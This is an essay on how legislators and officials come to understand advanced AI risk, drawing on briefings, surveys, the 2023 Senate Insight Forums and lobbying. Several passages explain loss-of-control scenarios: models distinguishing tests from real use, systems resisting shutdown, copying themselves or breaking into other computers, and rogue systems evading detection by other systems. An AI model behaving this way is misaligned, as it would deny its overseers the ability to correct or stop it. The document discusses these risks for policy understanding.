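# How policymakers come to understand AI risk: information gaps, briefings and patient explanation

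## Why many decision-makers have not heard the arguments

Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have tried to explain the risks of advanced AI to policymakers, meaning elected legislators, ministers, senior officials and their staff. They mostly do this by briefing legislators, individually or in groups, but many legislators have never had a briefing on the subject.

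The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a tracker that the world body of national parliaments updates monthly, listed activity in 68 countries by May 2026. Much of this activity concerns particular harms. Cyprus passed a law on deepfakes (fabricated images, video or voices of real people) in March 2026, legislators in Belgium and Bahrain took up bills on the same subject, and Colombia raised its penalties for AI-assisted identity fraud. A legislator can work on AI in this way for a whole term without hearing the argument that the most advanced systems might escape human control.

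### The arguments in brief

A briefing on that argument usually starts with how developers make these systems. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model is trained. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers feed large amounts of data through a network of simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. This produces an enormous set of numbers that performs well, but nobody chose the numbers one by one, and even the developers have a poor understanding of how they produce a given answer.

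Developers also increasingly build agents, systems that carry out a series of actions, such as writing and running code, with little human oversight. People could misuse these systems, for instance to attack computer networks or to get help with a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices with such a weapon.

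The other worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, so it can produce a capable system with a goal that nobody intended. Developers hope to catch this in testing, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If such a system could also make long-term plans and resist shutdown, people might not regain control. Some researchers think that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could in this way lead to the death of all humans, which they call extinction risk.

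Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, lists the wide spread of expert views on this risk among the report's main cautions. Bengio and colleagues, who wrote the report, judged from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. A legislator may therefore follow every step of the argument and still reject the conclusion, perhaps because she expects testing methods to improve in time. The briefing has not failed as an explanation in that case, because she understood the argument.

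### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

The best-known public statement of the worry includes none of these steps. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, released a single sentence for others to sign. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

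More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* by the day of its release, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. Very few politicians signed either, though the statement's list of signatories includes one member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister.

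CAIS wanted to make the concern easier to voice and to show people who held it how many others did. A single sentence without reasons suits that purpose, because people who disagree about the reasons can all sign it. It is less useful to a legislator, who learns that eminent people are worried but not why, and who may wonder about their motives. In the rest of the headline to *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is somewhat plausible for company heads, who gain if investors think their product is powerful. It is harder to apply to the professors who signed, who include specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology.

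### Staff, time and first impressions

The most obvious reason legislators know little about AI risk beyond the headlines is that they have few staff to look into it for them. García Martínez describes this shortage in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She is a policy advisor at ControlAI, a campaign group that seeks binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and she briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She writes that a member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staffers, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, while peers often have fewer and some have none. Most of the staffers she met knew little or nothing about AI, and those who wanted to learn more said they lacked the time.

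The Office of Technology Assessment did this kind of reading for the US Congress, writing reports on technical subjects for members and committees from the 1970s until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Its loss probably matters, but it cannot be the main cause of the gap, because Britain's Parliament still has a comparable office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, and most of the members whom García Martínez met knew little about AI. Even when such an office writes a good summary, somebody in the member's own office has to read it and decide that it deserves ten minutes of the member's day.

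That judgement often goes against AI, because so many other issues need attention. García Martínez describes inboxes so full that a legislator's silence doesn't show whether they are interested. Few constituents raise a danger that lies in the future. There is also a respectable argument for waiting, since a government that acts early may lock in ineffective rules. But one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A busy legislator can decide to wait without ever considering the risk of waiting.

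First impressions of chatbots make it easier to put the subject off. One British staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", a view she found fairly common. At a session of the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026), a participant from the UK Parliament estimated that about a third of staff and members were cynical about AI and saw it as hype, another third were enthusiastic, and the rest were curious but unsure. The speaker from the Austrian parliament recognised the pattern, though he thought there were fewer cynics in his own parliament.

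These people's impressions have some basis. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", meaning that the same system can answer expert-level science questions and then miscount the objects in a picture. They add that results on standard tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The mistake is to infer the limits of the technology from one dull exchange with a chatbot. Someone who has only asked for a recipe or a draft speech has not seen what agents do, and the argument about loss of control is mostly about agents.

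García Martínez estimates that around 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly just used a chatbot now and then for basic tasks. This is an advocate's impression. She reports no questionnaire, "somewhat familiar" has no fixed meaning, and the percentage represents fewer than 60 people if she met about 70. The parliamentarians she met were also not a cross-section of Parliament, since they had all agreed to a meeting. If curious members were more likely to agree, the rest know even less. But members who already knew the subject may have declined an introductory briefing, in which case the estimate makes Parliament look less informed than it is.

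### Who gets the minister's time

Ministers have far more help than backbenchers, but their understanding still depends on whom they hear from. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author examined the British government's published records of ministers' meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They counted 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry in meetings about AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on the subject. Google and its laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined.

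The two writers disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They wanted to show how efficient ControlAI's campaign had been, and a lopsided ratio helps that case. The published figures also match only roughly. At 8.7 to 1, 28 meetings would mean about 244 with industry, while the same table gives 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the department. The ratio is therefore better read as around nine to one, which is still a large imbalance. The underlying records are public, so anyone who doubts the count can redo it.

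The imbalance is harder to interpret. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, as lgonza and the co-author concede. The records show who attended but give only a rough idea of what they discussed, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the CAIS statement, so a meeting with industry could in principle be about extinction risk. García Martínez offers a little evidence that it usually is not. Several of the people she briefed, especially members of the Commons and their staff, told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. They may have been being polite, as she notes elsewhere that parliamentarians are. Their account can't be checked against public records, because British MPs, unlike ministers, do not have to disclose their meetings.

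### What officials say when researchers ask them

The most careful measurement of how informed officials feel concerns local government in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed random samples of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It received 524 complete responses in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and 504 in spring 2023. In both years, officials said what they expected AI to do to their communities and the country between 2025 and 2050, whether the government should regulate it, which policies would help, and whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI now.

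Over the two waves together, 54% did not feel adequately informed (the paper's own summary gives 52%), against 30% who did. A majority, 57%, also thought it unlikely that their local government would have to decide anything about AI in the next few years, which is a fair reason for not studying it. Some opinions nevertheless moved a good deal:

| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
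| agreed that the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| agreed, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| agreed, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| expected AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| expected that effect to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The rest of the data only partly support the idea that officials came to favour regulation because they had learned about AI's dangers in the intervening year. On the specific effects up to 2050, such as jobs, surveillance and the risk of war, Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change between the waves in their main analysis, which counted every "don't know" as a neutral answer. When they instead treated those answers as missing and estimated them, their combined index of positive effects fell in 2023. The evidence that expectations worsened therefore depends on the question and the method, while support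 for regulation rose on the simplest count. The researchers also note that the surge of attention to AI had not yet made local officials feel better prepared. Officials can evidently come to favour regulation while most of them feel that they do not know enough.

Each wave of the survey questioned a different sample, so the results cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. Local officials may also differ from state legislators or members of Congress. The reported questions cover matters such as misinformation, data security and income, but not loss of control or extinction, so the growth in support for "regulation" may be unrelated to the arguments in the CAIS statement.

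Newer figures on legislators themselves are scarcer and rougher. The National Assembly of Zambia surveyed all its members and staff before designing a training programme, and its director of information technology described the results at an Inter-Parliamentary Union webinar in April 2026. About 59% of respondents said they understood the ethical considerations around AI, 47% said they understood the privacy concerns, and 92% asked for continuous training. The answers also revealed widespread misconceptions. The webinar summary doesn't separate members from staff or give the number of respondents, so the figures are good evidence of demand for training but weak evidence of what Zambian legislators know.

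### Courses and written briefings

Several parliaments now run such training. In Austria, more than two thirds of the parliamentary administration's staff have completed a basic course on what AI can and cannot do, the law, and responsible use. Zambia held a two-day workshop with separate content for members, administrators and technical staff. The French National Assembly wrote a charter on which data staff may put into which tools, and Canada's House of Commons is planning training for members and political staff on the risks of using AI. These efforts would help with the chicken-recipe problem, since people who use a tool properly understand it better. But the courses mostly cover the risks of using AI, such as pasting a confidential document into a public chatbot. A member could finish one with a good grasp of data protection and still never have heard why Hinton signed the statement.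 Members could discuss that in Canada's Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology, a cross-party group that brings lawmakers together with experts.

American universities have tried short residential courses. Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) describes the first one that Stanford devoted to AI alone, held in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Over three days, 25 congressional staffers from both parties heard academics speak about the economy, data privacy, deepfakes, health care, competition with China and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. That account does not list loss of control among the topics. The course was also small. Congress has 535 voting members, so even if every staffer came from a different office, it reached fewer than one office in twenty. Stanford made the course annual, which increases the number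 of staffers trained, but staffers also change jobs. Other organisations have placed fellows with technical training in congressional offices for months at a time.

Governments that want a written account of the subject can read the *International AI Safety Report*. World leaders commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes what the evidence supports and where it is lacking, and each section on a risk ends with the difficulties that risk poses for policymakers. Because a yearly report dates quickly, the team also published two shorter updates in autumn 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update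 of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

Now that the report exists, decision-makers can no longer say that there is no neutral account. But it runs to about 150 pages before the references, and people will read even the three-page summary only if they already see some reason to open it. Readers also can't raise an objection with a document and get an answer. One parliamentarian, for example, told ControlAI's team that a company's board would surely stop a dangerous project. Advocates who favour one-to-one meetings are betting that decision-makers have been missing the chance to ask basic questions.

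### How one could tell whether an explanation worked

Whether that bet succeeds depends on what counts as success, and accounts of briefings often don't distinguish between different outcomes. A legislator who accepts a meeting, or asks a minister a question about AI, has given the subject attention. If she leaves the meeting thinking that extinction risk is more likely or more serious than she did before, her belief has changed. She takes a public position when she signs a statement, makes a speech, or cosponsors a colleague's bill by publicly adding her name to it. Policy changes only when a law, budget or regulation changes.

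Any of these results can occur without the others. The 68 countries in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker are evidence of attention. The American survey measured opinions given privately to a researcher. Lieu's signature in 2023 was a public position, but it changed no law. A legislator may be convinced but keep quiet because her party would object, or sign something she half believes because a trusted colleague asked her to. Evidence of one result is therefore poor evidence of the next, and the number of meetings an organisation holds is a measure only of attention.

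Even with a well-chosen measure, comparing people who attended a briefing with people who declined can mislead, because they may have differed from the start. Suppose a group invites 400 legislators to a briefing and 100 accept, perhaps because AI already worried them. A month later, 50 of those 100 (50%) support a bill on AI, compared with 45 of the 300 who declined (15%). If 40 of the 100 would have backed the bill anyway, the briefing won over ten people, which accounts for 10 points of the 35-point gap. The other 25 points are a selection effect, a difference that comes from who chose to attend.

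A randomised trial deals with this by drawing lots among the 100 who accepted. The group briefs 50 of them now and the other 50 after the vote. Both halves contain about the same share of people who were already worried, so any later difference larger than chance would explain comes from the briefing. In the example, the group would expect about 25 supporters in the first half and 20 in the second, a gap of 10 percentage points.

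With only 50 people in each group, however, chance will quite often produce a gap of 10 points even if the briefing has no effect. To be likely to detect a true effect that large, the organisers would need nearly 400 legislators in each group, or almost 800 in total, which is more than the House of Commons has. They could randomise the invitations instead, which would give them more people, but if only a quarter of those invited attend, a 10-point effect on attendees shrinks to an average of 2.5 points across everyone invited.

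Hatz and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind inside their survey. A randomly chosen group of officials read a two-sentence prompt before answering a question about AI's overall effect up to 2100. The prompt asked them to think of children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in that year. Their answers were 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.27. With roughly a thousand officials, the researchers could not tell a slight effect from none. A prompt this short is much weaker than a 45-minute conversation.

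## Washington in 2023 and 2024: staff meetings, Senate forums and the lobbying that followed

The people who explained AI to Congress in 2023 did not run trials, but they left accounts of whom they met and what they were asked, and the Senate published much of what its invited experts wrote. These records show how Congress went from its first briefings on AI to a point where a large lobbying industry was also briefing it.

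Congress was unusually ready to listen. "I've got to get educated," said Senator Josh Hawley in a story that Michigan Public (2023) carried that May. Hawley was the senior Republican on the Senate panel that held a hearing on AI rules on 16 May. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023) reported that he liked the idea of guardrails, but on what they should be, he said, "Nobody knows, right?" Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the panel, acknowledged that Congress lacked the expertise.

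### Fifty to seventy meetings with staffers

A researcher at CAIS, who wrote online as Akash and later as Orpheus, decided to talk to congressional offices himself. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, his interview with hath on the web forum LessWrong, describes the 50 to 70 meetings he held with staffers in May and June 2023.

He had been helping CAIS answer a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and he wondered what policymakers would make of the ideas in it. The vast majority of the people he asked in AI governance had never spoken to a congressional staffer. He consulted 10 to 20 of them about going to Washington. Several encouraged him, most thought the work important but confusing, and one fairly prominent person told him not to do it. Many feared that a clumsy messenger would do harm. The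 trip was his own idea, which CAIS approved, and he had little policy experience. To prepare, he rehearsed with policymakers he already knew, asked them for blunt criticism, and began with lower-stakes meetings.

He got the meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy and with whom he had no prior connection. It had a line or two about CAIS and mentioned the NTIA response. He gives no response rate, but the number of replies impressed him, and he doubts any other subject would have got him so many meetings.

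Most of the people Orpheus met were legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. The meetings were in congressional office buildings or on Zoom. He would ask whether the staffer had questions about AI, and usually the staffer preferred him to start. He introduced CAIS and said he worked on global security risks from advanced AI. He cited the one-sentence CAIS statement once it was out, sketched a few ideas from the NTIA response, including a licensing regime, and then waited for the staffer to respond.

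Some staffers asked more about extinction. Others wanted to know what a large language model is, how many companies build the most advanced systems, what to do about deepfakes, or how the country could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many thanked him for taking basic questions. The meetings came close to patient explanation but mostly lacked repetition. He sent everyone a follow-up message, but only a minority stayed in touch, and he thinks most of the trip's value came from them.

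In about 10% of offices, staffers told him their member was very interested and was thinking of introducing a bill or taking a central part in someone else's. If every meeting was with a different office, that would be five to seven offices. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. Staffers introduced him to two members of Congress. Even 70 separate offices would be about 13% of the 535 in Congress.

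The 10% is not a conversion rate (the share of people briefed who then do what the speaker asked), because those offices may well have been interested before he arrived, and interested offices were also more likely to answer his email. Orpheus acknowledges that staffers have to be kind to visitors and would never have told him that he had wasted their time. He therefore gives more weight to what he calls tangible signals, such as an introduction to a colleague or a look at a draft the office was working on. That is sensible, since an introduction takes more effort than a compliment.

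He had half expected staffers to treat extinction as science fiction, but most had no firm opinion, many found the danger plausible, and some were already worried. They then told him they were glad someone else was thinking about it, and that neither they nor their member planned to. In these meetings, disbelief was a smaller obstacle than the hundred other priorities staffers had. A busy staffer who hears only that a danger exists still doesn't know what to do about it.

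This may be why so many of them asked for draft legislation. Orpheus had none, and the NTIA response was more than 20 pages long, while staffers wanted a short text in the form of a bill. He says that next time he would bring one, along with business cards and a one-page handout on CAIS and its proposals, which he had produced only halfway through the trip.

He also regrets that he included loss of control and superintelligence in a longer list of dangers and rarely made them his main point. He would now emphasise them more, though advocates still disagree about how bluntly to speak. His meetings are therefore weak evidence of how Congress would have received the argument about loss of control, since a staffer who agreed that AI raises global security risks may have been thinking of terrorists or China.

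In a later review of the interview, Orpheus explains why that confusion matters. By then, he writes, Washington had accepted that AI is important for national security, so there was less use in repeating it. But the standard response of American officials to a dangerous new technology is to develop it before an adversary can, so a listener who has learned only that AI is powerful will conclude that the country should go faster. Orpheus thinks this response fails for AI mainly because of misalignment, the possibility that a system acquires goals its developers did not intend. Being ahead of China does not protect a country from its own system. A briefing that conveys the importance of AI without explaining this could push policy in the direction the speaker fears.

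### Closed briefings for senators

What staffers learn in meetings reaches a member only if they pass it on. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to reach members directly. By late July 2023 he had met more than a hundred experts, according to an interview carried by WUWM (2023), and had arranged three closed briefings for senators, including the first classified one on AI. The briefings began on 13 June (Hodge, 2023). The speakers on 11 July included Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence; Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense; and Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House science office (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

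The organisers had the modest aim of making senators comfortable with AI, so that it would not be "a boogeyman", as Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reported. That is a reasonable start for people who have barely used a chatbot. But a speaker addressing up to a hundred senators cannot start from what each of them knows, and a senator who does not understand what training is may hesitate to say so in front of colleagues. Meeting behind closed doors probably makes such questions easier to ask, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the speakers discussed loss of control. Defence and intelligence officials were on the programme, so senators may have heard more about what rival states could do with AI.

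After the July briefing, Schumer called for safeguards, which he described as "one of the hardest tasks that Congress has ever faced". Later that month, Hawley asked whether the leaders of both parties would be willing to act after so much talk.

### The Insight Forums

Schumer also thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough. With two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, he hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. More than 150 experts took part. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, moderated so that the experts could challenge each other. Senators at such a forum hear the objections along with the argument, an advantage over a briefing, but they then have to work out for themselves which side has the better case.

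Critics attacked the guest list from the start. More than half of the 31 participants the senators listed for the first session, on 13 September, worked for technology companies or had once run one. The list also included the presidents of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the Writers Guild and the American Federation of Teachers, so Lazzaro (2023) overstated the case in writing in a Fortune newsletter that the session consisted only of powerful technology executives. Lazzaro conceded that the later sessions were more varied, and quoted Mike Capps, the head of an AI company who attended the seventh, as saying that by the end there were "a lot of folks who do real work".

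Fewer senators seem to have come as the guest lists broadened. More than 60 attended the first forum, where they could hear Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, according to TelecomTV. The eighth forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", was held on the morning of 6 December. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists only two senators besides the four hosts who attended any part of it, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. A forum on national security later that day drew five besides the hosts. The two outlets may have counted differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 60 to six. Guests and staffers filled the room on 6 December, so the arguments may have reached more offices than the number of senators suggests.

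### Seventeen experts on "doomsday scenarios"

The eighth forum gave seventeen experts two hours, one for risks and one for solutions, or about seven minutes each if no senator spoke. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) describes the forums as meetings where senators asked executives what rules they could accept, but only seven of these seventeen experts came from companies or investment firms. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and asked the guests to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power.

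He then asked each of them to state, in 30 seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in essentially all intellectual work. P(doom) is slang for the probability of catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave a double-digit figure but thought the exact number unimportant. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Senators could learn from these answers how widely experts disagree but, as with the one-sentence statement, not the reasons. They had to read the written statements for the reasons, and these ran to as many as five pages each.

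Bourgon (2023) gave the bluntest warning, in *Written statement*. He argues that AI will probably soon surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and that it won't stop at the human level, since it didn't in chess. Developers "grow" these systems instead of designing them, so nobody can read a system's goals in its trillions of numbers. A system with different goals could be dangerous without being hostile, just as humans have driven many species to extinction without hating them, because our goals conflicted with their interests. He concludes that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to give it the right goals, human extinction is the most likely outcome. He adds that the AI systems of 2023 posed no such threat.

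The last step is the hardest to accept, because not knowing what a system will aim for is a good reason to worry but doesn't show that the aim would be fatal to us. Bourgon supports this step partly with MIRI's own judgement that the problem is nowhere near solved, which a senator has to take largely on trust. His proposals were correspondingly drastic: a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe. In the discussion, as he recalled the same day in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he stressed that governments can't reuse the approach of the past fifty years. Orpheus later urged advocates to explain the same thing.

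Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, claimed less about the future. He thought language models were probably one piece of AGI and that nobody yet knew what the other pieces were. His main example of how AI could go wrong was the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues the objective people gave it, but that objective is the wrong one. Social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks, for instance, learn to manipulate their users. A more capable system with a faulty objective could also act to stop people from interfering. He argued that language models are worse in one respect, because developers train them to imitate humans without knowing which human goals they absorb.

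Russell proposed that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of medicines and aircraft already do. Since "safe" is too vague to test, he suggested starting with plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. His case has a practical advantage over Bourgon's because it takes fewer steps to get from what a listener already accepts to the conclusion (a shorter "inferential distance"). A senator who supports testing drugs before sale can agree with Russell without believing that extinction is likely.

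Others in the room thought the fear itself was the problem. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, drew a line between a technology and its applications. An electric motor can go into a blender or a car, and governments should regulate the blender and the car, not the motor. Rules that treat a model as risky because developers used a lot of computation to make it are, on this view, like rules against high horsepower. Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, wrote that he could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He offered a rough calculation to illustrate how one might estimate the risk over a century:

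| Step in Ng's scenario | His estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading systems fail to spot it and stop it | less than 1 in 100 |
| The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone | less than 1 in 100 |
| All three happen | about 1 in 10,000,000 |

The method suits a briefing because people who disagree have to say which step they dispute. But multiplying works only if each estimate after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A system capable enough to escape its developers' control would probably also be better than most at avoiding detection and acquiring dangerous means. If the three figures were 10%, 50% and 10%, the result would be 1 in 200, 50,000 times higher. The result depends almost entirely on the inputs, which were guesses, and Ng himself says that his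 assumptions are debatable and that the calculation is only an illustration.

Ng also objected that leaders in Congress and the White House have limited time for AI, and that talk of extinction may distract them from products that are already risky. This is a fair worry, but Orpheus's meetings give it little support, because many of the staffers he met agreed that the danger was plausible and then went back to their other work.

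Omaar (2023), a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was sceptical in a different way. She accepted that very advanced AI could in principle cause a catastrophe by accident, through misuse, or by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. But she disliked the phrase "God-like AI", coined by the investor Ian Hogarth, because religious language polarises a discussion that needs facts. Schumer had himself spoken of a "digital god" that morning. She compared fear of AI to the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and halting the research would have been a mistake.

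An earlier false alarm is a reason for caution about new ones, but it doesn't settle whether this one is false. The physicists were also not trying to make a planet-destroying black hole, whereas AGI, as Russell points out, has been the AI field's goal since its earliest days. Omaar still thought policymakers had to contend with the risk, because experts disagree and policymakers can't tell which of them are right. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would define AGI, devise tests for it, and plan a response in case someone built it. For Bourgon, a warning that AGI had been built would come too late, because he wanted to prevent anyone from building it.

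Much of this dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Nobody could demonstrate in 2023 how a smarter-than-human system would behave. Russell and Bourgon thought this counted against the developers, who could not show that such a system would be safe, while Ng thought it counted against the people raising the alarm, who could not show a credible route to disaster. Okezue Bell, president of the campaign group Fidutam, reported another view, that tackling present harms such as discrimination and disinformation would help to prevent larger ones.

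People on both sides also questioned each other's motives. Russell told Miller that the people who put p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with money at stake. He did not name them, and because the meeting was closed, nobody who wasn't there can check. In his statement, Ng accused non-profits of inventing threats to raise funds, and large companies of exaggerating the danger to get rules that keep out competitors, which people in Washington call regulatory capture. Both charges may be partly true, so motives are a poor way for a senator to choose between the arguments.

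Afterwards Schumer told reporters that the panellists had brought a calmer approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Yet one of them had just told the Senate in writing that everyone would probably die if developers built smarter-than-human AI too early. Politicians often soften things for the press, so the remark is poor evidence of what Schumer believed. But people who brief politicians should expect their message to change as it is passed on.

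### What the senators took from the forums

The hosts wanted the forums to lead to laws. In December 2023 Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). He would not name them, saying committees would be more willing to take up ideas that nobody else had claimed. In May 2024 the four hosts published a "roadmap" of recommendations to those committees.

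The senators' most concrete recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-military AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year. They were more tentative about risk. They encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, and to work out when the law should require testing before release. They also noted that experts don't agree on a definition of AGI, and asked committees to find a better one, estimate how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy.

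The written statements help to explain this result. Bourgon and Ng disagreed about nearly everything, but both wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops federal technical standards, so that its experts could study AI risks. The senators supported that, but they passed on the question of the burden of proof to others, since the experts had split on it. Two Democrats and two Republicans could hardly have done much more after hearing seventeen people disagree. Their request to estimate the risks of AGI was a small but real result because it made the subject one for committees to investigate.

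It is harder to say whether the forums changed anyone's mind. In June, Schumer had already promised a forum on "doomsday scenarios", so his interest in the subject predated the forums, though perhaps not his private meetings with experts. The roadmap is a cautious public position and changed no law.

### Advisers inside the office

Another way to explain AI to legislators is to add someone who understands it to their staff. An adviser who works in the office for months can answer a basic question the day it comes up and turn a concern into the draft bill that Orpheus lacked. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, worked as an AI policy advisor in the Senate. *AI Governance and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor* (Booth, 2025) focuses on what federal agencies do, how existing laws already apply to AI, especially those on consumer protection in financial services, and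 which gaps need new legislation.

Her choice of topics suggests a limit of this approach. An adviser mostly works on whatever the office is working on, so an office can gain technical knowledge without hearing the argument about loss of control. An outside organisation could pay for advisers who know that argument well, but the office would then have to ask what the organisation wants, as it would with a lobbyist who offers a free lesson. Disclosing who pays would help, but a member with no other expert to consult would still depend heavily on one person's judgement.

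### Lobbyists who explain

By the time the roadmap appeared, Congress was hearing about AI from many other people. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts 2,136 people hired to lobby on AI-related issues in 2023, about four for every member of Congress. Counting each lobbyist once per client, the total rose from 1,552 in 2022 to 3,410 in 2023. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate influence, and its count covers every AI-related issue, so many of these lobbyists probably never discussed the risks of advanced AI. They still far outnumbered people like Orpheus, who came for two months.

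Much of the lobbyists' work was explanation. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, said of Congress that "they want to be educated" and called educating them the primary thing his group did. Another lobbyist, whose clients included IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Bloomberg Government that he had spent his career "explaining Washington to Silicon Valley and Silicon Valley to Washington". Orpheus had found that staffers were grateful to anyone who would take basic questions, and lobbyists could do this over repeated visits.

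Some of them had a specific argument against regulating the most advanced models. Attendees told Miller that when someone at the December forum suggested that AI alarm was really about regulatory capture, the other participants quickly dismissed the idea. Two months later Axios (2024) reported that Ben Horowitz, of Andreessen Horowitz, had called parts of President Biden's executive order on AI "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". In May his firm and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, were stepping up their visits to lawmakers' offices, according to Axios (2024). Axios (2024) also reported that Martin Casado, one of the seventeen experts at the December forum, had co-written a Wall Street Journal article arguing that large companies were "vying to control nascent technologies through regulation". Y Combinator planned to ask for policies that promote open-source AI, which anyone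 can download and modify.

This shifts the debate from whether a system could escape human control to who would profit from the rules, without answering Bourgon or Russell. A legislator could remember everything she heard in 2023 and still find it plausible, yet come to oppose licensing because she believed it would favor the largest AI companies.

The mood in Congress changed. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the hearing of 16 May 2023, at which senators and witnesses discussed licences and a new regulator, with a May 2025 hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". In January 2026, Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) judged that talk in Washington of regulating the most advanced AI companies had been largely drowned out. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power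 Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

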